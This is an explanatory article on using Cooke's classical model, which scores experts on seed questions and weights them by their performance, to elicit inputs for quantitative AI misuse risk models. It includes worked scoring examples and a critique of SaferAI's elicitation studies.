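# Seed questions and performance weights for expert panels in AI risk models: using Cooke's classical model

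## Why experts are tested before their judgments enter a risk model

Cooke's classical model is a method for combining the judgments of several experts about quantities that nobody has measured. The analyst also asks the experts questions whose answers are known, or will be before the study ends, and gives more weight to the experts who do better on them. Risk analysts have used the method since about 1990 to study nuclear accidents, volcanoes, invasive fish, food-borne disease and other subjects. AI risk modeling tries to quantify how likely AI systems are to contribute to serious harm and how bad that harm would be. It also depends heavily on expert judgment, so modelers have the same need to tell good judgments from bad ones.

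One AI risk is that someone uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, to help start an epidemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% when they assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% when they also assumed a set of safeguards. Under these safeguards, developers would keep their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The law would also require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

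An analyst who wanted to build that 0.4% up from its parts would need at least three numbers: how often a determined user gets past the jailbreak protections, how likely somebody is to steal the private weights, and what share of suspicious DNA orders screening would stop. The first is a question for machine learning specialists and the second for computer security specialists. Only the third belongs to biosecurity, and the study drew its experts from biosecurity and laboratory biology.

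Published misuse models multiply numbers of this kind together. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compute the expected yearly harm from one route of attack as

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success,

where the chance of success is itself a product over the steps of the attack. A further factor adjusts for how the developer releases the model. They set the parameter values in their cyber model themselves, for illustration, and write that a mature version should use elicited estimates. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, take some inputs from tests of the AI system and its safeguards, but leave the number of attempts and the damage per success to experts on the threat. Those two figures multiply everything else, so doubling either one doubles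 the estimated risk.

Suppose one security specialist puts the chance that an AI model's weights are stolen at 1% a year, another puts it at 20%, and the risk model multiplies by this figure. The final risk differs by a factor of twenty depending on whose estimate the analyst uses. Real disagreements can be wider. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, the median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damages was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more.

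Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, had six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) review a six-parameter model of attacks by lone actors, and reported the median of their answers. The median gives every reviewer equal weight, whether or not they are good at this sort of estimate. Equal weighting may well be sensible with eleven people and no scores to go on, but it is still a choice about how much each person's estimates should count.

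### Nodes, questions and percentiles

A *risk node* is one quantity in a risk model, such as the share of suspicious DNA orders that screening stops. Many nodes are conditional on earlier steps, such as the share of attackers already inside a company's network who reach its backups. A *target question* is a question about a risk node that the analyst puts to experts because no adequate data exist. A *seed question*, or calibration question, is also from the experts' field, and the experts don't know its answer, but the analyst does or will learn it during the study. A *panel* is a group of experts from one specialism who answer the same seed and target questions. The epidemic model above needs three panels.

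Recruiting people who understand both AI and the risk domain would be simpler than using separate panels. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) look for such people in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, but note how few there are. Participants in a workshop of 22 experts, described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), went further and said that meaningful estimates require both kinds of knowledge. Separate panels are therefore something of a compromise, and they work best when the analyst can split the model so that each node falls mostly within one specialism.

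Panelists answer each question with three numbers: their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. For the screening node, a panelist might give 30%, 60% and 85%. This means the panelist sees one chance in twenty that the true share is below 30%, an even chance that it is below 60%, and one chance in twenty that it is above 85%. The gap between the outer numbers shows how unsure the panelist is about a single true figure, not how much screening varies between DNA sellers.

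Panelists who state their judgments as percentiles can be tested on questions with known answers. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give the example of ten seed questions. If a panelist's ranges are right, about one of the ten true answers should fall outside the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Three or more would fall outside by chance 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time. The classical model's score for *statistical accuracy* is a probability of this sort (a p-value), based on a finer count of where the true answers fall among the stated percentiles, and a higher score is better. A separate information score favors narrow ranges, so that panelists can't do well by answering "somewhere between 0 and 100%" every time.

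### From reactor safety to scored experts

Nuclear engineers were the first to face this problem. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, diagrams that break a catastrophic failure into smaller events whose probabilities analysts can estimate separately. Jackson and colleagues single out the study as an inspiration for AI risk modeling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented how it had obtained its experts' judgments and opened the process to scientific review. According to Colson and Cooke, this revealed large disagreements among the experts, which the commission had no agreed way to resolve.

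In 1988 Cooke, Mendel and Thijs proposed scoring experts against empirical data. Roger Cooke's 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty* set out the full method, the classical model. The name refers to classical hypothesis testing. The analyst treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis and checks how well the data support it. By 2006 analysts had run 45 panels with seed questions. In 2017 the US National Academies recommended the approach for work on the social cost of carbon.

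Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, explain that the scoring is meant to help a group with differing views agree on a method before anyone knows what result it will give. For that to be reasonable, they argue, outsiders must be able to reproduce the result, the experts' numbers must face some empirical check, the scoring must encourage experts to state what they really believe, and nobody's judgment may count for less before the results are in. Anyone who later rejects the answer must then show which necessary condition the method violated. This seems a useful discipline in AI, where a developer may commission estimates of the risk from its own product.

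Analysts can test experts who judge an unmeasured quantity by asking them seed questions about related quantities that have been measured. One argument for this approach is that problems suited to expert judgment always have related quantities that can be measured. Nobody consults experts on the speed of light, because physicists have measured it, or on the inclinations of a god, because there is no relevant science. The toxicity of a new substance in humans lies between these extremes. Experimenters will not poison people to measure it, but they have measured toxicity in other species, and an analyst can build seed questions from those measurements.

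If an analyst can find no seed questions on which performance seems relevant to the targets, Cooke and Goossens advise giving up on a scientifically defensible pool and settling for a weaker goal, such as surveying what the expert community thinks. Colson and Cooke add that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends strongly on human behavior. Several nodes in a misuse model seem to depend on it in this way, such as the number of people who will attempt an attack.

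### The order of a study

A study of the US Great Lakes by Rothlisberger and colleagues (2012), which Colson and Cooke describe in detail, illustrates the whole method. It asked what losses ship-borne invasive species had caused the region in fishing, wildlife viewing and water use. Most of the target questions were about a world in which those species had never arrived, so nobody will ever observe the answers. Questions about AI *uplift*, the change in what a person or group can accomplish with an AI system's help, have the same counterfactual form.

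Before recruiting anyone, the analyst works out which nodes matter to the final result, since elicitation takes a lot of everyone's time, then writes the target and seed questions and tries them out. After that the steps are:

1. Recruit the panel. Rothlisberger and colleagues searched the scientific literature and asked senior researchers for names, and ended up with nine academics, consultants and government scientists.
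2. Train the panelists to express what they believe as percentiles.
3. Put the questions to them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) gives the usual order as seeds first and targets afterwards. The Great Lakes panel had 13 seeds and 41 targets.
4. Obtain the true answers to the seeds. In this case they were figures for 2006, such as pounds of fish landed commercially, which federal agencies published only after the interviews.
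5. Score each panelist on the seeds.
6. Turn the scores into weights, usually with a weight of zero below some cut-off in statistical accuracy. Seven of the nine Great Lakes experts received zero.
7. For each target question, take the weighted average of the panelists' distributions. The result is the *pooled distribution*, which the method's own literature calls the "decision maker", although no person is involved.
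8. Score the pooled distribution on the seeds as well, give the panelists feedback, and document the whole study.

The pooled distribution then goes into the risk model as the value of that node, uncertainty included.

The analyst uses seed questions to test the individual experts, to set their weights, and to test the pooled judgment. An analyst who decides against performance weights can still use the seeds for both tests, so good seeds are worth writing either way. When Rothlisberger and colleagues gave all nine experts equal weights, the pool's statistical accuracy on the 13 seeds was 0.044. The performance-weighted pool scored 0.928, but the comparison is biased in its favor because the same 13 questions had set its weights.

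Murray and colleagues use a different procedure for AI risk, the IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate alone, discuss their estimates, and revise them before the analyst aggregates the revised numbers. No step compares an expert's estimates with known answers. They did check one cybersecurity expert who was reviewing a baseline model, by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasoning. He objected to all three. This is good evidence that he was paying attention and could spot a wrong number, but the check did not test whether his own 90% ranges would contain the truth nine times in ten, as seed questions do.

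### How experts have scored

Experts are tested because credentials do not identify the people whose ranges are statistically accurate. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) compiles 49 studies from 2006 to 2019, with 516 experts in total. Only 133 of the experts, about a quarter, passed at the 5% level, which required a statistical accuracy above 0.05. If all 516 had stated correct ranges, roughly 26 would have failed by chance, but 383 failed.

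Many of the experts who failed did so by a wide margin. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke had analyzed earlier, more than half of the experts scored below 0.005 and about a third below 0.0001. Within a single panel, the best and worst scores usually differ by four or more orders of magnitude. All nine members of the Great Lakes panel had extensive experience of the subject, yet their scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion.

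Most of the 49 studies had one or two experts with acceptable scores. Among the earlier 33, about two-thirds had at least two such experts and about a fifth had none. So an analyst can reasonably hope that someone on a panel is statistically accurate, but should allow for the possibility that no one is.

These figures need careful interpretation. A panelist who answers more seeds faces a stricter test, and Cooke and colleagues did not adjust their tally for that. When seeds share a common cause, a single surprise can give a well-calibrated expert a low score. An expert may also know a field thoroughly and still score low by stating ranges that are far too narrow. Such ranges are still a problem for a risk model, because the model uses them as inputs.

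Colleagues also seem unable to pick out the good performers. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another tracked years of experience and publication records but not performance on the questions. Weights based on citations did poorly too, and could produce combined judgments with unacceptably low statistical accuracy.

A forecasting study in biosecurity accidentally produced something like a seed question about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants when an AI system would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and most said after 2030. By April 2025, the institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already could. More than three-quarters of the experts held doctorates, and the superforecasters had also expected it to take longer. One question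 is far too few to tell the better panelists from the worse. This one also concerned the pace of AI progress, and most of the people asked had studied biology or medicine. A machine learning panel might have been better placed to answer it.

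## Computing the scores and the weights

A panelist's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins: below the 5th, from the 5th to the 50th, from the 50th to the 95th, and above the 95th. If the percentiles are right, the true answer falls in these bins with probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05.

Suppose two experts have answered the same ten seed questions. The true answers fell into Expert A's four bins 0, 5, 4 and 1 times, and into Expert B's 3, 2, 2 and 3 times. Six of the ten true answers therefore fell outside B's ranges, when only about one should have.

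### Statistical accuracy

The analyst first divides the counts by the number of seeds, N, to get observed frequencies s₁ to s₄, and compares them with the stated probabilities p₁ to p₄. The measure of the gap is the relative information of s with respect to p:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty bin contributes zero. The sum is zero when the frequencies match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The test statistic is

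T = 2N × I(s, p).

For A, the sum is 0 + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.0749, and multiplying by 20 gives T = 1.50. B's sum is 0.751, so T = 15.0.

If a panelist's percentiles are right and the seeds are independent, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the four frequencies must add up to one. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a variable with this distribution is at least as large as T. In most spreadsheets the formula is CHISQ.DIST.RT(T, 3), which gives 0.68 for A and 0.0018 for B.

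Small differences between these scores mean very little. Ten answers can't split exactly into 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, so nobody can score 1 on ten seeds. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the best possible counts as 1, 4, 4 and 1, which score 0.83. It also describes two experts with identical ranges, one of whom gets four medians exactly right. That expert scores only 0.39 while the other scores 0.83, because a true answer equal to the median counts as falling in the lower bin.

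The chi-square approximation is also rough with only ten seeds. Statisticians usually want an expected count of at least five in each bin, or one at a minimum, and ten seeds give an expected count of only 0.5 in each outer bin. Ten seeds can reveal only gross differences between experts, such as the one between A and B. Cooke accepts this limit in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (2022), but argues that panels usually contain gross differences.

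The score also depends on the number of seeds. If B had answered twenty seeds with the same frequencies, T would be 30 and the accuracy about one in a million. To compare two panelists who answered different numbers of seeds, the analyst keeps each person's frequencies and uses the smaller N in the formula for both. Seeds that share a cause need a further correction, since they carry less information than the same number of independent seeds.

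### Information

The information score measures how concentrated a panelist's answers are. Concentration needs something to be compared with, and the classical model uses a flat distribution over a range that is the same for the whole panel. For each question the analyst finds the lowest and highest values, L and U, among all the panelists' percentiles and the true answer, if known. The background range extends this by 10% of its width on each side:

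from L − 0.1 × (U − L) to U + 0.1 × (U − L).

If A answers 20, 40 and 70, B answers 35, 40 and 50, and the truth is 75, then L is 20, U is 75, and the range runs from 14.5 to 80.5. When the question asks for a percentage, the analyst can use 0 to 100 instead.

Let r₁ to r₄ be the shares of this range that the panelist's four bins take up. The information score for the question is

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄).

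A's percentiles divide the range from 0 to 100 into shares of 0.20, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30, which gives an information score of 0.39. B's percentiles divide it into shares of 0.35, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50, which gives a score of 1.45. A panelist's overall information score is the average over the seed questions. For simplicity, this example uses 0.39 and 1.45 as the two panelists' averages.

The true answer affects this score only by occasionally stretching the range, so anyone can score highly by giving narrow answers. A wide answer can also score highly if it concentrates probability in a small part of its interval. Hanea and Nane compare the answers 40, 50, 60 and 15, 17, 75. Both score about 1.15, because the second panelist, despite the wider interval, places 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. One extreme answer stretches the range and raises everybody else's score, so analysts can't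 strictly compare information scores across panels.

For some AI risk nodes, such as the yearly chance that somebody steals a model's weights, panelists' answers will differ by orders of magnitude. Hanea and Nane suggest a logarithmic background when answers to a question span more than four orders of magnitude. The analyst then applies the same steps to the logarithms of the answers. When a probability is very small, a panelist may want to give 0% as the 5th percentile, or the same number for two percentiles, but then a bin can have zero width and the formula breaks down. The analyst has to ask the panelist again for distinct percentiles inside the possible range.

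### From scores to weights

The combined score is statistical accuracy multiplied by information. Dividing each panelist's combined score by the panel's total gives the weights.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each bin | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Test statistic T | 1.50 | 15.0 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.39 | 1.45 |
| Combined score | 0.27 | 0.0026 |
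| Weight without a cut-off | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 1 | 0 |

B's information score is almost four times A's, but B's accuracy is lower by a factor of nearly 380. To match A's weight, B would need an information score of about 147. Information grows only logarithmically as ranges narrow, with each halving adding roughly 0.6, so B's ranges would have to shrink to around 10⁻⁷¹ of the background range. Among 322 real experts in studies before 2006, Hanea and Nane found no information score above 3.81.

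Among panelists of similar accuracy, narrower ranges can affect who scores higher. If A had halved every range, for example by answering 30, 40 and 55 instead of 20, 40 and 70, A's information score would rise to 0.97. If two more true answers then fell outside A's ranges, giving counts of 1, 4, 3 and 2, A's accuracy would drop to 0.31, but the combined score would rise slightly, from 0.27 to 0.30. With a third extra miss (counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2), accuracy and the combined score would both be 0.10. On ten seeds, narrower ranges can therefore make up for a couple of misses, but not for a record as poor as B's.

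If the analyst sets a cut-off, α, the rule becomes:

weight is proportional to accuracy × information if accuracy ≥ α, and is zero otherwise.

A conventional cut-off of 0.05 or 0.01 leaves A with all the weight. Many studies instead choose the cut-off by optimization. The analyst drops the least accurate panelist, recomputes the weights, scores the new pooled distribution on the seeds as if it were another panelist, and repeats this until one panelist remains. The analyst then uses the cut-off that gave the pool its highest combined score. Cooke (2008) credits the idea to the statistician Simon French in *Response to discussants*. Optimization typically leaves only one or two panelists with any weight. Some practitioners prefer a cut-off low enough that everyone keeps some weight, which Cooke considers not really consistent with the theory, although he says it has worked well. Because the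 optimized cut-off is chosen to maximize the pool's score on the seeds, the pool's advantage on those seeds is not evidence that the cut-off helps on new questions.

Panelists with zero weight still influence the result a little, because their answers help set the background range. Removing such a panelist from the data can change the other panelists' information scores, and therefore the pooled result.

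*Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) reports that, on real data, weights chosen directly to give the pool the best score generally do not reflect how well the individual experts performed. A panelist could reasonably object to such weights, and they might encourage people to tilt their answers toward a result they wanted.

The table shows *global weights*, which give each panelist the same weight on every question. With *item weights*, the analyst multiplies accuracy by the panelist's information score on each question, so the weights vary between questions. A third panelist with the same accuracy and average information as A would have the same global weight. But on a question where A answers 20, 40, 70 and the third panelist answers 30, 40, 55, A's item weight is 0.29 and the third panelist's is 0.71. Item weights make sense if panelists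 give narrower ranges on the questions they know more about, but it is less clear whether they do. Item weights gave the pool a higher combined score than global weights in 41% of the 74 studies that Hanea and Nane examined, and Cooke has only anecdotal evidence that training makes item weights work better.

### The pooled distribution

For each target question the analyst turns a panelist's three percentiles into a full distribution by spreading the probability evenly within each bin, out to the ends of the background range. The pooled distribution is the weighted average of these. If Fₑ(x) is the probability that panelist e gives to values up to x, and wₑ is the panelist's weight, then

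F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + …

Suppose the target is the percentage of suspicious DNA orders that screening stops, and A answers 20, 40 and 70 while B answers 75, 80 and 90. With performance weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the pool's percentiles are about 20, 40 and 75. B's 1% weight moves the 95th percentile up from A's 70. With equal weights, the pool's percentiles are 22, 71 and 89. At the median, 60% of suspicious orders get past screening under performance weights and 29% under equal weights. A model that multiplies by this share would give about twice as much risk under performance weights as under equal weights.

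Averaging the panelists' percentiles instead would give 47.5, 60 and 80. That pool puts only a 5% chance on values below 47.5, although A thinks such values more likely than not. Averaging percentiles tends to produce ranges too narrow. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that pools made this way failed the accuracy test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies.

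### Whether honest answers pay

Under a *strictly proper* scoring rule, panelists get the best expected score only by stating their real beliefs, so they have no incentive to misstate them to gain influence. The classical model's weights have this property in the long run, as the number of seed questions grows. Cooke (2016) gives the proof.

The argument is roughly as follows. A panelist who believes the seeds are independent but states percentiles that do not match their beliefs must expect the bin frequencies to settle somewhere other than 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The relative information then approaches a fixed positive number, so T grows in proportion to N, and the panelist's accuracy eventually falls below any positive cut-off. An honest panelist expects their accuracy to be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages about one half. The information score can't put the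 first panelist ahead, because the proof assumes it stays between two fixed positive limits. The theory requires a positive cut-off but doesn't determine its value.

The guarantee is only approximate for an actual panel, which answers ten or twenty seeds. Suppose A's honest percentiles are 20, 40 and 70 on every seed, and A's beliefs are spread evenly within the bins. Averaged over all the possible counts for ten seeds, A's expected accuracy is about 0.44. If A reports 21, 40 and 68.5 instead, expected accuracy falls to 0.41, but information rises from 0.39 to 0.43, and the expected combined score rises by about 3%. Panelists are unlikely to try this, because they would need great faith in their own calibration, and most experts' ranges are already too narrow.

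The guarantee also applies only to the panelist's percentiles on average, not to each question. A panelist could deliberately report medians that are too low on half the seeds and too high on the other half, and the overall frequencies would still be correct. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights give experts an incentive to report honestly for each variable, and in general they do not.

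### Scoring answers together or one at a time

Other scoring rules do give that incentive. The Brier score, for example, is based on the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), and lower is better. An analyst could score every answer this way and add up the results. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) argue in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that proper scores encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. The incentive exists on a single question, so it does not depend on long-run performance or on the questions being independent.

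Cooke objects that rewarding honesty is different from rewarding quality, and he illustrates the difference with a coin. An expert says that the chance of heads is one half on each of 100 tosses. Heads and tails then earn the same score, so the expert's total is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. Yet 100 heads in a row would be overwhelming evidence that the expert was wrong. Scoring each toss separately and adding up the scores loses that evidence, because it lies in the pattern across all the tosses. The classical model therefore counts how many true values fall in each bin over the whole set of seeds.

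The coin example shows that a sum of separate scores can't test one expert in isolation. It can still compare two, since anyone who had said 90% before each of the 100 heads would have earned a much better total. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) gives a second example, which shows a problem with such comparisons. Two forecasters each give chances of rain for 1,000 days, assigning 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% to 100 days each. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly the stated share of days. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days in every group below 50% and on 99% of the days in every group above. The second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong, but their average Brier score is 0.18, which is better than the first forecaster's 0.34 because lower scores are better.

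Cooke's warning against basing decisions on the second forecaster's numbers seems mistaken for simple decisions. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would be right on 990 days with the second forecaster and on 750 with the first. Whatever the threshold, and however inconvenient precautions are compared with getting wet, a person who takes the second forecaster's numbers at face value never does worse overall than one who does the same with the first's. The Brier score favors the second forecaster because the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones extremely well.

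A risk model instead multiplies probabilities, so each one has to be about right. If the second forecaster's 45% went into the product for an event that happens 1% of the time, the result would be 45 times too high. This is a good reason to put statistical accuracy first when the answers are inputs to a risk model, but a weaker one when somebody only has to choose between two actions.

For quantities rather than events, the usual proper score is the continuous ranked probability score. It adds up the squared gap between the panelist's cumulative distribution and a step at the true answer, and lower is again better. The score depends on the units, so an analyst can't sensibly add one in dollars to one in days. It also lets a panelist make up for more misses with a narrower distribution. Nane and Cooke consider true answers spread evenly between 0 and 1. A panelist who thinks they lie between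 0 and 0.7 misses 30% of them, and one who thinks they lie between 0.3 and 0.7 misses 60%, but both have an expected score of 0.197. A panelist who states the correct distribution still scores better than either, at 0.167.

Nane and Cooke also devised a version that does not depend on units, and used it to build another test of accuracy. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to simulated experts with known biases. The test did not detect experts who consistently guessed too high, and it favored those whose ranges were too wide. The chi-square measure detected both faults.

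The chi-square measure depends only on which bin each true answer falls in, so it doesn't reflect the size of a miss. If a panelist's 95th percentile is 70, a true answer of 71 counts against them as much as one of 7,000. This omission is serious for a node such as the damage from a successful attack. An analyst can partly correct for it by reporting how far the true answers fell from each panelist's medians alongside the official scores.

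### Software

The standard program is Excalibur, a free application that Delft University of Technology originally developed. It computes all the scores and weights and shows how the results change when the analyst removes a seed or a panelist. It accepts three, four or five percentiles per question. With five (the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th), there are six bins, and the chi-square test has five degrees of freedom. Excalibur does not let the analyst fix the background range in advance, so the pooled distribution for a percentage can extend below 0 or above 100 and need trimming afterwards.

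Analysts who prefer to write scripts can use Anduryl, an open-source Python package. *Update (1.1) to ANDURIL* ('t Hart, Leontaris and Morales-Nápoles, 2019) introduced it as the successor to a Matlab toolbox, and *Update (1.2) to ANDURIL and ANDURYL* (Rongen, 't Hart and colleagues, 2020) added a graphical interface. For a small panel, analysts can check the program's accuracy and information scores by hand in a spreadsheet.

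## Stating risk nodes as measurable quantities and writing seeds that resemble them

Seed questions should resemble the target questions, so the analyst has to decide the form of the target questions first. This is difficult because many nodes in published AI risk models are probabilities of single events, while the classical model scores experts on uncertain quantities that have one true value, such as a percentage or a sum of money.

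### What SaferAI asked its experts

SaferAI, an organization that researches AI risk management, has published some of the most detailed elicitations for AI risk models. Malcolm Murray is the first author of the three studies described here. The earliest, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), was a pilot on a single node. Experts estimated how likely a cybercrime group with an LLM's help was to develop and deploy malware successfully inside a large company. As an indication of the LLM's capability, they saw the hardest task it could solve from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. They answered the question once for each of five tasks, which the fastest human teams had solved in times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

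The researchers invited twenty experts, and seven answered every question. Each gave one percentage per task, discussed it in a small group and revised it. The researchers then averaged the answers, leaving out two experts who had misread the question. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without an LLM. They put the chance at 30–35% with the LLMs of the time and at 40–65% with an LLM that could solve the hardest tasks. The classical model could not have scored these answers, because a single percentage doesn't show how unsure the expert is.

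Murray and colleagues do ask for ranges in the full methodology of December 2025. For each node, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used this format for a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The model had ten nodes, including the number of attackers, the chance of passing each step and the damage per attack. Each node had five levels of AI capability, so every expert had to answer 50 questions twice, with a discussion in between.

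The researchers combined the answers by running a simulation that repeatedly picked one expert at random and took all the values from that person. Each expert was equally likely to be picked, so this amounts to equal weights. The methodology has no seed questions, only "simple calibration exercises" for practice, which do not affect anyone's weight.

The researchers also checked for overconfidence by comparing each expert with the group. They reasoned that an expert who is far from the group's average should give a wide range, and they measured how closely each expert followed this pattern. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. As they acknowledge, this does not test the experts against the truth, since all nine could be far from it. The check can identify an expert who is overconfident compared with colleagues, but not a panel that is overconfident as a whole.

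The human panel covered only one of the nine attack scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers used LLMs to simulate experts, and one human expert reviewed the results. Where both gave estimates, the LLMs' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Nobody had tested the human experts on questions with known answers, so it is hard to tell which group was more accurate, or whether their agreement on probabilities is a sign of accuracy.

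SaferAI's researchers seem well aware of the gap. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend "structured elicitation with calibration" and list calibrated expert judgment among priorities for future work. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues, several of them from SaferAI, still called calibration against ground truth an unresolved challenge for LLM-simulated experts. Performance weighting is also known in this field. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which evaluates LLM panels for estimating risk, mentions it among the established elicitation protocols.

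Adding seeds to a study like the ransomware one would be a comparatively small burden. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) identifies the time experts spend answering as a major burden of additional seeds. Ten seeds would have raised the number of questions per expert in the ransomware study from 50 to 60.

SaferAI's answer format would have to change, though. Suppose an expert gives a range of 20% to 90%, with a best guess of 50%, and is 60% confident in the range. The analyst still doesn't know the expert's 5th and 95th percentiles. One common adjustment stretches each side of the range in proportion, here by 90/60, but that gives 5% and 110%, and the upper value is impossible. SaferAI also treats the best guess as the most likely value, while the classical model needs the median, and the two can differ widely for a skewed quantity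 such as damage per attack. It is simpler to ask for the 5th, 95th and 50th percentiles by name, in that order, so that experts still consider the extremes before they settle on a middle value, as they do in SaferAI's format.

### From a probability to a frequency

Consider the chance that ransomware attackers who are already inside a company's network will reach its backups. A panelist can say 45%, but any particular group of attackers either reaches the backups or doesn't, so no true value of 45% exists to compare the answer with. The analyst can ask for a frequency instead:

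> Out of every 1,000 ransomware intrusions in 2027 at companies with 50 to 249 employees, in how many will the intruders encrypt or delete at least one backup?

A panelist might give percentiles of 250, 450 and 700. Somebody with access to all the cases could count the true number, so the classical model can treat it as an uncertain quantity. The answer still gives a probability for a single intrusion. If the panelist has no reason to expect one of the 1,000 intrusions to go differently from another, their probability for any one of them is the mean of their distribution divided by 1,000. The percentiles also show how unsure they are about the overall rate.

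SaferAI already does something similar with its simulated experts. Murray and colleagues tell the LLMs that attackers' skill and targets' defenses vary, and ask for the mean chance of success across all attempts. The human experts in the pilot were given a less precise question, and they asked how good the company's defenses were, how skilled the average group was at using LLMs, how long the group had, and whether the LLM could solve the task once or consistently. Anyone writing a question about a defined population has to settle most of these points before the experts answer it.

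The population also matters when the model multiplies the probabilities of successive steps. Suppose half of all companies have weak defenses, where attackers pass each of two steps 60% of the time, and the other half have strong defenses, where they pass each step 20% of the time. Overall, 40% of attackers pass the first step. Three-quarters of those attackers are at companies with weak defenses, so 50% of them pass the second step, and 20% of all attackers pass both. A panelist who pictures all companies when answering about the second step will say 40%, and the model will calculate 16% instead of 20%. The second question therefore has to begin "Of the intrusions that passed the first step". In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues asked for each step's chance of success given success in the previous one.

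The population should be large. In an example from Hanea and Nane, an expert is asked how many of ten coral reefs will become diseased and gives a median of one. The only lower number is zero, but a 5th percentile of zero implies a one-in-twenty chance that fewer than zero reefs will be diseased. Chance also affects the answer more when the population is small. A panelist who is certain that a rate is 10% should still expect 0 to 4 cases out of 20, but roughly 85 to 115 out of 1,000. For the same reason, a seed based on real records should state how many records there are.

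Hanea and Nane also warn against unfamiliar framings, such as asking about a ratio when experts usually think about its inverse. If security specialists think about how many days a company takes to detect an intrusion, the analyst should ask for the number of days and convert it afterwards.

Restating a node as a frequency has drawbacks. A frequency averages over differences within the population, so the analyst learns little from the answer above about companies with unusually good backups. A more serious problem is that some events have no natural population. If the node is the theft of one particular developer's model weights in 2027, "out of 1,000 developers like this one" describes companies that don't exist, and each panelist may imagine different ones. Nobody will ever count the answer. The target question may still be usable, since nobody will observe the Great Lakes without invasive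 species either, but the analyst can't write a seed of quite the same form. It may help to split the node into steps, some of which have a population. One step might be the share of authorized break-in tests at technology companies in which the testers managed to copy a protected file.

### Testing judgments about single events

If a node has to remain a single event, Cooke has a separate test for yes-or-no questions. Panelists answer many of them by choosing from a fixed list of probabilities, such as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. For each probability p on the list, the analyst takes the n events to which the panelist gave that probability and finds the share s that actually happened. The test statistic adds up the gaps:

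T = sum of 2n × [s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))]

As in the test for quantities, the analyst converts T into statistical accuracy with a chi-square distribution, here with one degree of freedom for each probability the panelist used.

This test needs many more questions than the one for quantities. Every percentile question has the same four bins with the same probabilities, so all the seeds contribute to a single comparison. Yes-or-no questions are spread over up to ten probabilities, and each probability needs enough events of its own.

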